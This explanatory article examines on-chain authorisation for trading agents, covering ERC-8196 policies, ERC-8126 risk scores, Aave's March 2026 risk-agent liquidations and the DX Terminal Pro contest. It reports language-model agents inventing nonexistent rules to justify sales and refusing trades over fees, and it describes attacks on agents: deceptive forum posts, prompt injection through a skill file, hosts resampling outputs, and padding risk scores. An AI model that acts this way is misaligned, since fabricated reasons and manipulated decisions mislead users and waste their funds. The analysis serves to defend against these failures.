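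Revocation has to happen on the blockchain. ERC-7715 lets an application ask the wallet to revoke a permission, but if the wallet only deleted its own record, the agent's signed delegation would still work. Even when the revocation is sent to the blockchain, B may see it waiting in the public queue and pay a higher fee to make one more swap first. If the treasury has a nine-day timelock like the ENS endowment's, a one-week grant will expire before the revocation takes effect. A treasury with slow governance should rely on low caps and short expiry times, or let a group that can act faster disable grants.

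A treasury may not want its agents to delegate at all. Delegations are stored off the blockchain, so the treasury has no list of the agents to which agent A has passed authority, and agent B may be much easier to deceive than A. To prevent delegation, the treasury would have to restrict which addresses may use the grant.

### ERC-8196: a policy for AI agents

ERC-8196 puts the policy on the blockchain from the start. The owner registers it with the wallet contract and receives its hash. For every action, the agent signs a message containing this hash, the contract to call, the value, the call's data and a single-use number that prevents anyone from submitting the same message again. The wallet checks the signature and the policy before executing the action.

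A policy specifies its owner, its agent, and its start and end times. It lists permitted contracts, blocked contracts, and permitted actions such as "transfer" or "swap". It caps the value of each transaction and can also cap the daily total. The final field sets the maximum risk score the agent may have under a companion standard, ERC-8126.

These fields leave a lot to the developer. The daily cap is optional, and the cap on each transaction does not limit the total. Both caps are in wei, but a sale of USDC usually sends no ether because the amount is in the function's arguments. A wallet that compared only the attached ether with the cap would let the agent sell all the treasury's USDC at once. The standard also has no field for the recipient of a swap, which the ENS policy checks. Developers can add code for these checks, but two wallets that both follow ERC-8196 can then offer very different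 protection.

The list of actions has a similar gap, because the agent signs the word "swap" but the standard does not specify which functions count as swaps. The developer on Base made his wallet work out the action from the function code in the call, so an agent cannot sign one action and execute another.

An owner cannot edit a registered policy. To give the agent more freedom, the owner registers a new policy, and the old one remains valid until the owner revokes it or it expires. If an owner tightens the rules and forgets to revoke the old policy, the agent can keep using the looser one, as karpatkey could while both versions of its permissions were active. In Cronian's thread, ziemen4 raised the more basic concern that the scheme is secure only if nobody can register a malicious policy.

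#### The audit trail

ERC-8196 requires a log in which each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If someone alters the fifth entry, its hash no longer matches the one in the sixth, so an auditor can see that the log has changed.

To save fees, the wallet may store the log off the blockchain and periodically record a single hash of many entries on-chain. Without that hash, whoever keeps the log could secretly alter an entry and recompute all the later hashes, or delete the last few entries. The log is evidence only that an entry has not changed since it was written, not that the agent's stated reason for a trade was true.

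#### Manipulation of the agent's randomness

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Someone who runs the agent's software, called its host, can exploit this by asking repeatedly and submitting only the answer they like. Suppose an agent rejects a bad trade 95 per cent of the time, independently on each attempt. A host that asks 20 times gets at least one approval with a probability of

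1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The proposed remedy is a commit-reveal scheme. Before the model runs, the host publishes the hash of a random number. The model uses this number to make its random choices, and the host reveals the number afterwards. Anyone can check it against the hash, so the host cannot change the number after seeing the answer.

ERC-8196 implements only part of this. The agent's signed message contains the hash, and the standard defines an error code for a number that does not match it, but the interface has no function for revealing the number. A bigger problem is that the wallet receives the hash together with the finished action, so a host could run the model 20 times and then commit to whichever number produced the approval. Preventing this would require making the hash public before the model runs and having someone rerun the model with the revealed number. Cronian and Johnson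 acknowledge that manipulation by hosts remains a risk and recommend several independent hosts for high-value agents.

### What an ERC-8126 score measures

An ERC-8196 wallet must look up the agent's ERC-8126 score before every action. *ERC-8126* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026), which is also Final, defines it as a risk score from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. Competing private services compute it off the blockchain and may charge for it. They run up to five checks:

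- Whether the agent's token contract exists and has known weaknesses.
- Whether its picture is authentic.
- Whether its contract code has common flaws.
- Whether its website is reachable and secure.
- Whether its wallet has a transaction history and appears in databases of known threats.

The overall score is the average of the checks that apply. The token, picture and code checks apply only if the agent's entry in the ERC-8004 registry lists such items, so an operator can easily improve the score by adding harmless ones. Suppose an agent's wallet scores 60 because of a suspicious history and its website scores 0. The average is 30, so a wallet that accepts scores only up to 20, the limit for low risk, rejects the agent. If the operator then adds a genuine picture that scores 0, the average falls to 20 and that wallet accepts the agent, though the suspicious history is unchanged.

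Cronian and Johnson seem to have anticipated part of this problem. ERC-8196 calls for wallets to reject an agent whose history shows malicious activity, such as funds from a sanctioned source, even if its overall score looks acceptable. But the lookup it prescribes returns only the overall score, and only the holder of the agent's wallet can see the detailed results. An owner enforcing this rule therefore needs another source of information. The history check is still worth having because it can exclude a known thief, but a thief with a new address and some ordinary transactions may pass.

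None of the five checks tests how well the agent makes decisions. An agent that sells ether at half price whenever it reads an instruction to do so in a forum post could have a perfect score. The website check shows that an address responds securely, but not what code runs behind it, as a participant pointed out to Cronian, who posts as cybercentry, in the forum thread *ERC-8126*. In a research proposal of January 2026, Cronian asked how much a one-time check misses when someone takes over a wallet or website later. The proposal's detection rates for the checks are forecasts, not test results.

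The lookup does not show who computed the score or when. ERC-8126 also makes the on-chain lookup optional, so a contract may not be able to get a score. In the later discussion of *ERC-8126* (Cronian and others, 2026), a participant objected that users had no defined way to find and verify a score. Cronian answered that providers would publish results and could later record them in ERC-8004's registry, and promised a separate discussion of the details. For now, a wallet's owner has to choose a provider and trust that it is competent and has not colluded with the agent.

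The policy field minVerificationScore has a misleading name, because it sets a maximum. With a setting of 20, the wallet must accept a score of 10 and reject one of 85. A developer who relied on the name would do the reverse. The developer on Base asked for a clarifying note or a test, and Cronian replied that the text already specified the rule. His wallet gives unknown agents a score of 100, which is the safe choice because a default of 0 would let every unrated agent through.

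### On-chain rules and off-chain judgement

B can follow every rule and still make a bad trade. Suppose a false forum post convinces B that the price of ether is about to double. B buys $1,000 of ether at a fair price, for the treasury's account, on the first day. The treasury may have needed that USDC for salaries, but the signatures prove only that the treasury authorised A and that A authorised B.

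*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (July 2026) argues that rules a contract can check must be combined with off-chain judgement. This seems right, because a contract can compare an amount with a cap or a recipient with a list, but it cannot determine whether a forum post is genuine or whether a purchase fits the DAO's plans. Cronian accepts this limit for ERC-8196. When a developer asked whether a policy could withhold payment until someone had verified the result of a task, Cronian replied that the standard "stops at authorisation time".

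The same forum post may also fool whoever reviews the swap, but the treasury can limit the damage by giving the reviewer only the power to refuse. In MetaMask's system, a custom restriction could require the reviewer's signature on each swap above $200, in addition to the existing rules. A reviewer who approves everything then leaves the treasury no worse protected than before, and B's maximum is still $1,000. However, a cautious or unavailable reviewer also blocks good actions. This matters little for an optional purchase, but it could be expensive when an agent needs to add collateral to a loan before it is liquidated.

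*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) says that a delegation, as well as transferring authority, should settle responsibility and accountability, specify roles and boundaries, make the intent clear and give the parties a way to establish trust. The chain from the treasury to B transfers authority well and sets boundaries fairly well. It doesn't make the intent clear, because neither delegation records what the swaps are for. A reviewer would have to get this from the treasury separately.

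When B wastes $1,000, the signatures show that A chose B, but neither delegation obliges A or its operator to repay the treasury. A treasury that wants compensation for B's mistakes therefore has to arrange it with A's operator before signing the first delegation. In the ERC-8196 thread, a participant called KBryan argued that a policy shows what a wallet's owner allows, not that everyone affected has agreed to the agent's mandate. KBryan suggested referencing ERC-8001, under which all required parties sign their acceptance before an agent acts. Cronian declined, to keep ERC-8196 focused on the wallet.

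## Aave's risk agent and the liquidations of March 2026

Aave, the largest lending protocol in DeFi, lets software change some of its settings. On 10 March 2026, a program with this power lowered the maximum price at which Aave would value one kind of collateral. The new maximum was below the market price, and within two minutes traders had seized collateral from 34 accounts that should have been safe. The program spent no money, so a spending cap would not have stopped it.

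Aave calls such programs risk agents. Chaos Labs' *[ARFC] Dynamic Calibration of CAPO Parameters via Risk Oracles* (2025) proposed this one, with formulas that calculate settings from a token's past yields. Neither the proposal nor the reports on the incident mention a language model, so this was automated software rather than an AI agent in the sense used so far. But Aave, like the owner of an AI agent, had to decide what an outside program could change and who would check it.

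### Collateral, liquidation and wstETH

To borrow from Aave, a user first deposits collateral worth more than the loan. Aave calculates the loan's health factor by multiplying the collateral's value by a percentage called the liquidation threshold and dividing the result by the debt. If the health factor falls below 1, anyone may repay part of the debt and take collateral of the same value plus a bonus. This process, called liquidation, protects the people whose deposits Aave has lent out.

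The collateral was wstETH, a version of the token stETH that gains value as staking rewards accumulate. The staking protocol Lido issues stETH for ether that it stakes. In March 2026 one wstETH was worth about 1.229 stETH. Aave's oracle prices wstETH by multiplying this exchange rate by the price of ether.

Aave's E-Mode setting lets users borrow more ether against wstETH than against an unrelated token, because wstETH and ether normally move together. Many users run the same borrowing loop as the small treasury in the ENS example, with wstETH as collateral and ether as the debt. A crash in ether's price hardly affects such a loan, since the collateral and the debt both lose value, but a small error in the exchange rate between wstETH and ether is much more dangerous.

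Suppose a user has deposited 1,000 wstETH and owes 1,150 ether, with a threshold of 95 per cent. The health factor is

1,000 × 1.2289 × 0.95 / 1,150 ≈ 1.015.

If Aave's exchange rate falls to 1.1939, the health factor becomes 0.986 and anyone can liquidate the loan, even though the collateral is really worth 79 ether more than the debt.

### Why Aave caps the exchange rate

An attacker might instead push the exchange rate up, for example by donating tokens to the contract that calculates it or by stealing a key that controls it. The attacker could then borrow against the inflated collateral and never repay. Aave's defence is the Correlated Asset Price Oracle (CAPO), which limits how fast the rate can rise. Its cap is

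C = R × (1 + g × d/365),

where R is a past exchange rate, g the maximum yearly growth and d the number of days since the date attached to R. R and its date together form the anchor. If the market rate is above C, Aave uses C.

The anchor has to be updated from time to time, or the cap can drift too far above the market rate. Chaos Labs' proposal gives g as 9.68 per cent for wstETH, whose actual growth was about 3.1 per cent, so the gap widens every month. Rekt's *Aave* dates the wstETH anchor to February 2024. With the stored ratio of 1.1572, the cap would have reached about 1.39 by March 2026, and an attacker could have inflated the rate by 13 per cent before the cap had any effect.

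### Who could change the cap

Aave's token holders approved automatic updates in three stages. An off-chain vote in July 2025 backed Chaos Labs' proposal. Another in November backed *[ARFC] Chaos Risk Agents*, in which Chaos Labs and BGD Labs, one of Aave's developers, specified the contracts that would carry updates into Aave. Finally, the *Risk Agents maintenance proposal* activated the CAPO agent for 14 tokens on Ethereum.

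An update starts in Chaos Labs' off-chain engine, which calculates new values and publishes them in a contract called the Risk Oracle. An automation service run on Chainlink, a network that also supplies prices to Aave, then triggers a contract called the Agent Hub. The Agent Hub checks general conditions, such as the time since the last update, and passes the values to a smaller agent contract. Another contract compares the values with the current settings, and the agent contract then writes them into Aave. It can do this because the DAO gave it the RISK_ADMIN role.

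The DAO controlled every contract downstream of the Risk Oracle and could revoke the agent's role. The security firms Zellic and Hexens had audited the framework. But Chaos Labs still chose the values, and no person had to approve individual updates.

Every three days, the agent could change R by at most three per cent and g by at most ten per cent of its value. The July proposal had allowed R to change by five per cent every 14 days. Chaos Labs reduced the step when it decided to update both values together, but it also shortened the wait between changes. R could now rise by almost 16 per cent in 14 days, through five steps of three per cent.

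Aave runs several separate lending markets on Ethereum. Two of them, Core and Prime, share the wstETH price feed, so a wrong cap would affect both.

### The morning of 10 March

LlamaRisk's *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026) reconstructs the sequence. LlamaRisk was Aave's second risk adviser, besides Chaos Labs.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 09:45 | The approved proposal executes and activates the agent |
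| 11:46 | The agent's first update lowers Aave's price for wstETH from $2,534.76 to $2,462.77, and liquidations begin in the same block |
| 11:48 | The last of 47 liquidations takes place |
| 13:13 | Chaos Labs confirms that it has paused all Risk Oracle updates |
| 14:11 | Chaos Labs confirms that it has found the cause |
| 15:54 | BGD Labs and Chaos Labs correct the settings manually |

LlamaRisk noticed the liquidations within minutes, but even an immediate repair would probably not have saved any borrowers, because automated traders had already found every vulnerable loan. Only a check before the update took effect, or a delay with a guardian, as at Spectra, could have protected the borrowers.

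BGD Labs and Chaos Labs made the repair through an older manual route that needed both their signatures. It allowed changes of up to five per cent, according to *[ARFC] Manual Risk Agents (manual AGRS migration)*. Correcting R required an increase of slightly more than three per cent, so the agent could not have undone its own mistake in one step.

Aave also cut the wstETH borrowing limit to one token in both markets. This was sensible because anyone who borrowed wstETH at the false price would have owed less in Aave's accounts than the tokens were worth. Four days later, ACI and Chaos Labs' *[Direct to AIP] Re-enable wstETH Borrow Caps on Ethereum Core and Prime* (2026) proposed restoring the limits of 180,000 wstETH on Core and 70,000 on Prime.

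### How a permitted update produced a false price

Chaos Labs' *Exchange Rate Misallignment on wstETH Core and Prime Instances* (2026), its post-mortem, explains the error. The engine wanted an anchor from seven days earlier, when the exchange rate was 1.2282. With g at 9.68 per cent, that would have produced a cap of

1.2282 × (1 + 0.0968 × 7/365) ≈ 1.2305,

just above the market rate of 1.2289. But the stored ratio was 1.1572, and the three per cent limit allowed it to rise only to 1.1919. The engine submitted 1.1919 and kept the date from seven days earlier. The cap therefore became

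1.1919 × (1 + 0.0968 × 7/365) ≈ 1.1941.

Chaos Labs gives the result as 1.1939, so the growth rate in force was probably a little lower. Either way, the formula added only one week's growth to 1.1919, although wstETH, at its usual growth, had last been worth that about a year earlier. Aave therefore valued wstETH about 2.85 per cent too low.

The update broke none of the rules. The table combines the agent's limit on R with the price contract's checks, which LlamaRisk (2026) listed in a later proposal.

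| Requirement | The update | Result |
|---|---|---|
| R changes by at most 3% in three days | From 1.1572 to 1.1919 | Passed |
| The date is later than the stored one | 3 March 2026 | Passed |
| The date is at most 180 days old | 7 days | Passed |
| R is no higher than the market rate | 1.1919 against 1.2289 | Passed |
| The cap is no lower than the market rate | 1.1939 against 1.2289 | No such check |

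The contract also requires a minimum age for the date and a nonzero ratio. The update met both requirements and stayed within the agent's limit on changes to g.

Each limit makes sense separately. The limit on R stops someone who takes over the engine from suddenly raising the cap, and a recent date keeps the cap close to the market. But whether a value of R is safe depends on its date. At a market rate of M, the cap is high enough only if

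R × (1 + g × d/365) ≥ M.

With R at 1.1919 and g at 9.68 per cent, the date had to be at least about 117 days old for the cap to be high enough. A date 122 days old would have given the cap that Chaos Labs wanted, 1.2305, within all the limits. With a date only seven days old, no permitted ratio was high enough, because 1.1919 was already the maximum. Under the original five per cent limit, the cap would have been about 1.217, still almost one per cent too low.

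### What borrowers lost and who paid

A liquidator who repaid 100 ether of a borrower's debt should have received wstETH worth 101 ether, including the one per cent bonus on these loans. At Aave's false price, the liquidator would have received 84.6 wstETH, actually worth about 104 ether. The borrower would therefore have lost almost four ether, of which only one was the ordinary bonus.

The published totals differ mainly because they measure different things. LlamaRisk counted 47 liquidations, which affected the 34 accounts that Chaos Labs counted, so some accounts were liquidated more than once. Chaos Labs reports that about 10,938 wstETH was liquidated. The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) values this at about $26 million, whereas Rekt says $27.78 million. LlamaRisk reports $26.6 million of repaid debt and $27.6 million of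 seized collateral. Protos' *Oracle error adds to turmoil at DeFi giant Aave* cites figures from Chaos Labs' dashboard of $21.2 million for Core and $5.7 million for Prime. These add up to $26.9 million, the value of 10,938 wstETH at Aave's false price. At the price one block earlier, the same amount was worth $27.7 million.

The borrowers' loss differs from all of these sums because liquidation also cancelled their debt. Chaos Labs puts the liquidators' gain at about 499 ether. TokenLogic's *[Direct To AIP] wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement* (2026) puts the borrowers' loss at about 512 ether. The difference is roughly the 13 ether that Aave collected in liquidation fees. LlamaRisk estimated $1.03 million on the day, while 512 ether was worth $1.06 million at that morning's price.

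TokenLogic, which manages finances for the DAO, proposed refunding the borrowers in full, with one extra ether as goodwill. The agent's update was visible in the public queue before it executed, and a trader paid in an auction for the right to liquidate loans immediately after it. Under the auction's rules, 90 per cent of the payment, about 141 ether, went to the Chainlink node that sent the update. Chainlink agreed to give this to the DAO towards the refund. BGD Labs later persuaded another trader to return 41.62 ether. Deducting these sums and Aave's own fees reduced the cost to the DAO to 316.94 ether, or about $650,000.

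This was less than the maximum of 345 ether that Chaos Labs estimated in its post-mortem, but that estimate was too low at the time. Chaos Labs seems to have subtracted the 13 ether in fees from a total that did not include them. TokenLogic first put the DAO's cost at about 358 ether.

Chaos Labs correctly stressed that Aave had incurred no bad debt, meaning loans whose collateral no longer covers them. But this is a weak defence, because valuing collateral too low makes Aave liquidate too early, which harms borrowers and leaves lenders safer than they need to be. A forum participant made much the same point and added that the DAO would still pay for the refund.

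ApuMallku, a delegate who votes on behalf of other token holders, supported the refund but wanted Chaos Labs to repay the DAO, directly or through deductions from its fees. Otherwise, ApuMallku argued, the DAO's contractors would have no financial reason to test their work properly. That may go too far, since a contractor can also lose its contract. But whoever could have prevented a mistake should usually pay for it, and neither the borrowers nor the token holders could have prevented this one. TokenLogic's list of recoveries contains no payment from Chaos Labs.

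### Was it an edge case?

In its post-mortem, Chaos Labs denied that the incident reflected a flaw in the design of CAPO or of the off-chain engine. LlamaRisk disagreed about the engine, pointing out that the contract's three per cent limit was fixed and public, so the engine should have produced values consistent with it. In a later reply, Chaos Labs accepted responsibility as the engine's operator and described a gap between the off-chain and on-chain parts. It also conceded that setting the ratio and its date as a pair can produce wrong configurations when a limit applies to the ratio. Chaos Labs thus seems to have accepted most of LlamaRisk's argument.

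LlamaRisk's main criticism was that a simulation would have caught the error. Chaos Labs could have run the update on a copy of the blockchain and checked whether the cap was above the market rate. Simulation before signing cannot rule out state drift, the problem that Proof-Gated Signing addresses, but this error didn't depend on the blockchain's state changing after the simulation. Anyone could have found it with simple arithmetic from the proposed ratio, the date and the market rate.

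Chaos Labs replied that it had run extensive simulations and tests, but that none covered such an old anchor. It said its engines had made thousands of updates without incident and CAPO had worked for about two years. It added that wstETH normally grows by less than 0.1 per cent in a week, far below the three per cent limit. The required jump of 6.1 per cent arose only because nobody had updated the anchor for over a year.

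Thousands of successful changes to other settings are weak evidence of the CAPO agent's reliability, because this was its first update. Chaos Labs' *[ARFC] Supply and Borrow Cap Risk Oracle Constraint Specification* (2025) counts 140 earlier updates, but these changed how much users could deposit or borrow.

This agent could be expected to encounter old anchors. The *Risk Agents maintenance proposal* justified the agent by citing the danger of leaving settings unchanged for long periods. LlamaRisk's later list shows that seven other tokens assigned to the agent still had old anchors in April: weETH, osETH, ezETH, cbETH, rETH, ETHx and sUSDe. Their ratios needed to rise by 5.4 to 6.7 per cent. If the agent had applied the same method to them, it would have set their caps too low as well. Rekt also repeats a claim, without evidence, that the engine had calculated a similar mismatch for wstETH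 a month earlier, before the agent was connected. If this is true, Chaos Labs missed a warning.

#### Closed code and the interest-rate agent

LlamaRisk also complained that it could see what the engine sent to the blockchain but not the code that produced it. It cited an earlier dispute about another of Chaos Labs' agents, which adjusted slope2, the setting that determines how steeply interest rates rise when users have borrowed nearly all of a token. High rates are meant to bring some of it back.

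According to LlamaRisk's *Retro* (2026), on 6 February WETH borrowing passed the point at which slope2 applies. The agent first responded by cutting slope2 from 8 to 6.5 per cent. It later kept slope2 below 8 per cent for 125 hours, although LlamaRisk understood 8 per cent to be a published minimum. When borrowers had taken 99.85 per cent of the available WETH, the highest interest rate the formula could produce was 9.18 per cent, compared with 22.45 per cent under the old fixed setting.

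Chaos Labs replied on the same page that 8 per cent was a starting value rather than an enforced minimum, and that the cut was deliberate. Staking yields were falling and new stakers faced a wait of more than 60 days, so a sudden rise in rates might have driven many leveraged borrowers to sell at once. Chaos Labs noted that the market recovered without losses for lenders.

The economic argument is plausible, but Chaos Labs' reading of the rules is harder to accept, because under the published specification, slope2 would start at its minimum and stay within fixed bounds. More importantly for the DAO, outsiders could not tell from the blockchain whether the agent had malfunctioned or Chaos Labs had changed its policy. Access to the code would have helped settle this. In March, by contrast, outsiders could identify the error from the public numbers alone.

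LlamaRisk's third complaint was that it could not block an update. It asked to become a co-signer, so that risky changes would need its approval as well. LlamaRisk stood to gain from this, since it was competing for influence and later for a larger budget. It had also supported both the July and November proposals. In July it warned that a growth rate set too low would undervalue users' collateral, but it didn't notice that an old ratio with a recent date could do the same. A co-signer is therefore useful only if it checks the result of an update, not just whether the values match what the other party announced.

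### Reviewing the worst permitted update

LlamaRisk's most useful proposal was to review each agent before the DAO gives it power, by working out what would happen if it made the most extreme update its limits allow. The reviewer only needs to know which settings the agent can change, by how much, and what they affect. Because this doesn't require seeing the agent's code or estimating how likely a bad update is, the method is also suitable for a language model.

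For the CAPO agent, the review might start with the lowest permitted cap. The proposal limits the "relative change" of the ratio, R, to three per cent, which suggests that the agent could lower it as well as raise it. If so, the agent could have cut R from 1.1572 to 1.1225. If it had also dated that ratio seven days back and reduced the growth rate by a tenth, the cap would have been about 1.124, or 8.5 per cent below the market rate. Any loan with a health factor below about 1.09 would then have been open to liquidation, whereas the March update exposed only those below 1.0288.

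A fresh anchor would reduce this danger but not remove it. From 1.2282, a three per cent cut would still lower the cap to about 1.193. Chaos Labs says the incident required a very old anchor, which is correct for its own engine's method, but a hacked or faulty engine could have caused nearly the same damage at any time.

The reviewer should then consider repeated updates. If nobody intervenes, the agent can cut R by another three per cent three days later. It can also loosen the cap too much, since ten successive increases of ten per cent would raise the maximum growth rate from 9.68 to about 25 per cent in less than a month. A limit on each change, like a budget that refills, slows the damage but does not limit the total.

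Such a review would have revealed the missing check, that an update must not put the cap below the current market rate. Chaos Labs planned to add this check off-chain, with a margin for expected growth. It also planned to choose the anchor's date to fit the ratio the contract will accept, as in the 122-day example. These measures would have prevented the March error, but a check in the contract would be safer because an attacker who controlled the engine could skip the off-chain measures.

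Chaos Labs was more cautious about putting restrictions on-chain. It objected to a proposed circuit breaker that would pause liquidations after an unusual fall in the price. CAPO must sometimes hold Aave's price below the reported market rate, because an attacker may have inflated that rate. This is a good argument against requiring the cap to stay above the market rate at all times, but a much weaker one against a check that applies only when someone changes the settings. If an attacker inflated the market rate, the check might reject a legitimate update, but the old cap would remain in force. The cap would be looser for a while, but a manual update could correct it.

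### What Aave changed

In April 2026 Chaos Labs announced that it was leaving Aave, and its Risk Oracles have published nothing since 8 April. As a result, some of the safeguards it had planned no longer serve a purpose. LlamaRisk took over the manual updates together with Aave Labs, the company that develops Aave, and both must now sign each change. LlamaRisk also announced a proposal to remove the on-chain access of Chaos Labs' oracles, which would otherwise remain active, like the endowment's old token approvals.

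LlamaRisk became the co-signer it had asked to be. Manual changes had already required two signatures, and BGD Labs and Chaos Labs had shared the same account before they left. Now the settings that the agents had changed without human approval required two signatures as well. When a forum participant asked what would happen if the two signers disagreed, LlamaRisk (2026) replied that it recommends changes and Aave Labs reviews their technical side and security. It did not describe a way to resolve a deadlock.

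Another proposal, *[ARFC] Manual Risk Agents (manual AGRS migration)*, would have separated the roles more clearly. A Risk Pilot would submit an update, and a Risk Guardian would have one day to cancel it. The proposal named Chaos Labs as the Pilot and LlamaRisk as the Guardian, so it became outdated when Chaos Labs left. It also started with manual changes and left automated agents, including the one that failed, for a later step.

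The return to manual updates left some anchors out of date, and by late April the oldest was 810 days old. The cap for sUSDe, a token that earns yield on a dollar-pegged token, was 52 per cent above its exchange rate on Ethereum. Its maximum liquidation threshold was 94 per cent, so in the worst case an attacker who inflated the rate to the cap could owe about $143 for every $100 of real collateral. LlamaRisk proposed new anchors for 21 market and token combinations and a cut in the maximum yearly growth for sUSDe from 50 to 11.17 per cent. It matched each ratio to its date, which avoids the March error.

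In the longer term, LlamaRisk planned to rebuild the automated system with code that the DAO controls. In its renewal proposal, LlamaRisk included a CAPO oracle that would validate updates before execution, and accepted operational liability for the changes it signs. Token holders approved the renewal in an off-chain vote. The proposal ranked the oracle sixth among its first eight projects and did not list a public review of the worst permitted update as a deliverable. This omission is unfortunate because the review would take little effort and would help the DAO judge LlamaRisk's own agents.

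In August 2026, TokenLogic's *[ARFC] GHO Stewards Signer Update* (2026) proposed letting any two of LlamaRisk, TokenLogic and Aave Labs approve changes to the settings of GHO, Aave's stablecoin. One absent or unwilling signer would no longer be able to block an urgent repair, but two careless signers could still approve a bad update.

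## DX Terminal Pro's 3,505 agents trading real funds

In DX Terminal Pro, language models chose what to buy and sell with their users' money, whereas Aave's risk agent applied formulas that people had written. DX Research Group (DXRG), which builds experimental financial systems, ran the trading contest on Base for 21 days, from 26 February to 18 March 2026. DXRG members also wrote the paper describing it, *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), so most of the figures come from the contest's operator.

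Users put ether into 3,505 vaults, smart contracts that each held one user's money. The agents could trade 12 memecoins, tokens whose price depends almost entirely on how much attention they attract. Every swap cost 2.3 per cent, of which 2.0 went to the protocol and 0.3 to liquidity providers. About every five minutes, DXRG's servers sent each agent a new prompt with prices, the vault's holdings and the user's instructions. All the agents ran on the same model, Qwen3-235B, which had to reply with one action: buy, sell or observe (do nothing). The servers sent 7.5 million of these prompts, which led to about 300,000 on-chain actions and about $20 million in trades.

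The tokens also competed with each other. DXRG periodically eliminated the token with the lowest market value, used that token's remaining liquidity to buy the leading token, and compensated its holders in the leading token, a process it called reaping. DXRG (2026) announced that it planned to let humans trade only the last surviving token, and warned that the agents might act unpredictably.

### What the agent's key could do

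The agent's key could call only one function of the vault, which swapped tokens on the exchange Uniswap. It could not withdraw money, change the vault's settings or the user's instructions, transfer ownership or call other contracts. The owner's key could deposit ether, withdraw ether that the agent had not spent, change the settings, pause the agent and liquidate the vault in an emergency. But owners could not choose individual trades.

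Like karpatkey's role at ENS, this one did not prevent bad trades.

The separation also depended on owners keeping their private keys away from other software. skills.sh's *DX Terminal Pro* is an instruction file that lets a general-purpose AI assistant manage a vault, and it requires the owner's private key. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *dx-terminal-pro* (2026), a security check of this file, rated it high-risk. The assistant could withdraw ether, which the vault did not let its own agent do, and the outside data the assistant read exposed it to prompt injection.

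### Hard limits and preferences

Users could set two numerical limits. They could cap each swap at between 5 and 100 per cent of the vault's ether, and they could cap slippage, the price change tolerated between decision and execution, at between 0.1 and 50 per cent.

Users could also set five sliders, each from 1 to 5, for trading frequency, token risk, trade size, holding time and diversification. They could add up to eight written strategies, each with a priority and an optional expiry time. The vault contract stored all of these settings, but the sliders and strategies affected trades only as text in the prompt, which the model could misread.

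| Control | Where it applied |
|---|---|
| The agent's key can only make swaps | Vault contract |
| Maximum trade size and slippage | DXRG's execution system; a second check by the contract is unconfirmed |
| Permitted tokens, sufficient balance, minimum output | DXRG's execution system; a second check by the contract is unconfirmed |
| Sliders, written strategies, waiting times between trades | Prompt |

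Barton and colleagues call the limits in the second and third rows hard constraints, and describe an off-chain policy layer that checked trades before submission. They don't say whether the vault contract also checked the trades. This hardly matters if the agent just makes mistakes, because its orders have to pass through the policy layer anyway. But if only that layer checked which tokens were permitted, someone who stole the agent's key could bypass it, create a worthless token and make the vault buy it.

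The limit on trade size applied only to each swap. Suppose a user chose the strictest setting, 5 per cent, and the agent bought something at each of its 12 decisions in an hour. The share of the ether left would be

0.95¹² ≈ 0.54,

so the agent would have spent 46 per cent of it. Barton and colleagues mention no daily budget.

The prompt instructed agents to wait about 20 minutes before buying the same token again, and about 40 minutes before buying back a token they had just sold. A server could easily check these times, but DXRG allowed exceptions for urgent user strategies, and deciding whether a strategy is urgent requires interpreting its wording. DXRG could have made the waiting time a hard limit that users could switch off, so that the model didn't have to judge urgency.

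### Five failures before launch

DXRG revised the prompt 24 times in about three weeks before the launch. It ran tests with about 2,000 agents at a time and replayed 3,000 recorded scenarios with different prompts. To learn why agents acted as they did, it had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sort 4,900 samples of their written reasoning. These tests revealed five recurring mistakes. None required the agent to exceed a hard limit, so the policy checks could have accepted all the resulting trades.

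#### Invented rules

Agents justified 57 per cent of their sell decisions with rules that did not exist, such as "Rule A". An agent could read its own earlier decisions, so it could mistake a rule it had invented for precedent and sell again, paying another fee. DXRG removed wording that sounded like law, explained that past decisions were only context, and forbade invented rules and thresholds. The share of sell decisions based on invented rules then fell to 3 per cent.

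The problem came back in the live contest. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up published in September, reports fabrication in 13.3 per cent of trades, falling to 6.1 per cent over the three weeks. Fabrication also appeared in 41 to 54 per cent of decisions to observe. These figures cover different decisions from the 3 per cent, so they do not measure exactly how much worse the agents became. Still, they show that a prompt that almost eliminates a mistake in tests may not do so with real users and a changing market.

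#### Refusal to trade because of fees

One version of the prompt mentioned the 2.3 per cent fee in its eighth paragraph, and agents cited the fee in 3 per cent of their reasoning. When DXRG moved the same sentence to the first paragraph in the next version, the figure rose to 74 per cent. The model and the market data were unchanged.

The effect is so large that position clearly mattered. But the comparison may not isolate position perfectly, because the same new version introduced minimum rates for doing nothing, which could have given agents more occasions to mention fees. Agents could also cite fees without changing their decisions. Better evidence of changed behaviour is that fees were initially the main reason for 32.5 per cent of agents' decisions to observe rather than trade, and this share fell below 10 per cent after DXRG placed the fee next to the tokens' typical daily price moves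 of 10 to 50 per cent.

DXRG regarded the refusals as a failure, which is understandable if a user has asked for an active trader. For the user's wealth, it is much less obvious. Buying and selling again costs about 4.5 per cent even if the price stays the same, since

1 − 0.977² ≈ 0.045.

Only 16.2 per cent of the vaults in the live contest finished with a profit, so an agent that refused every trade would have done at least as well as about five in six of them. A company that charges a fee for each trade and keeps it also has a reason to prefer active agents. Here the protocol's share of the fees was about $400,000.

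#### Misread token rules

When a token called DOGPANTS was about to be eliminated in a test, its price crashed and the agents submitted 4,938 sell orders in three hours. Holders were entitled to compensation, so keeping the token could have been the better choice. The prompt had mentioned the crash first, and the agents concluded that their reason for holding the token was no longer valid.

DXRG rewrote this part to begin with the compensation. In the affected test group, the share of capital that the agents had invested rose from 42.9 to 78.0 per cent. Barton and colleagues present the new text as information that left the decision to the agent. That is mostly fair, but the version from the contest's last day also included a warning that selling early could forfeit compensation and add fees, and it listed no advantage of selling. Whether holding was better depended on the size of the compensation,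 which the agent still had to judge.

#### Soft numbers treated as hard rules

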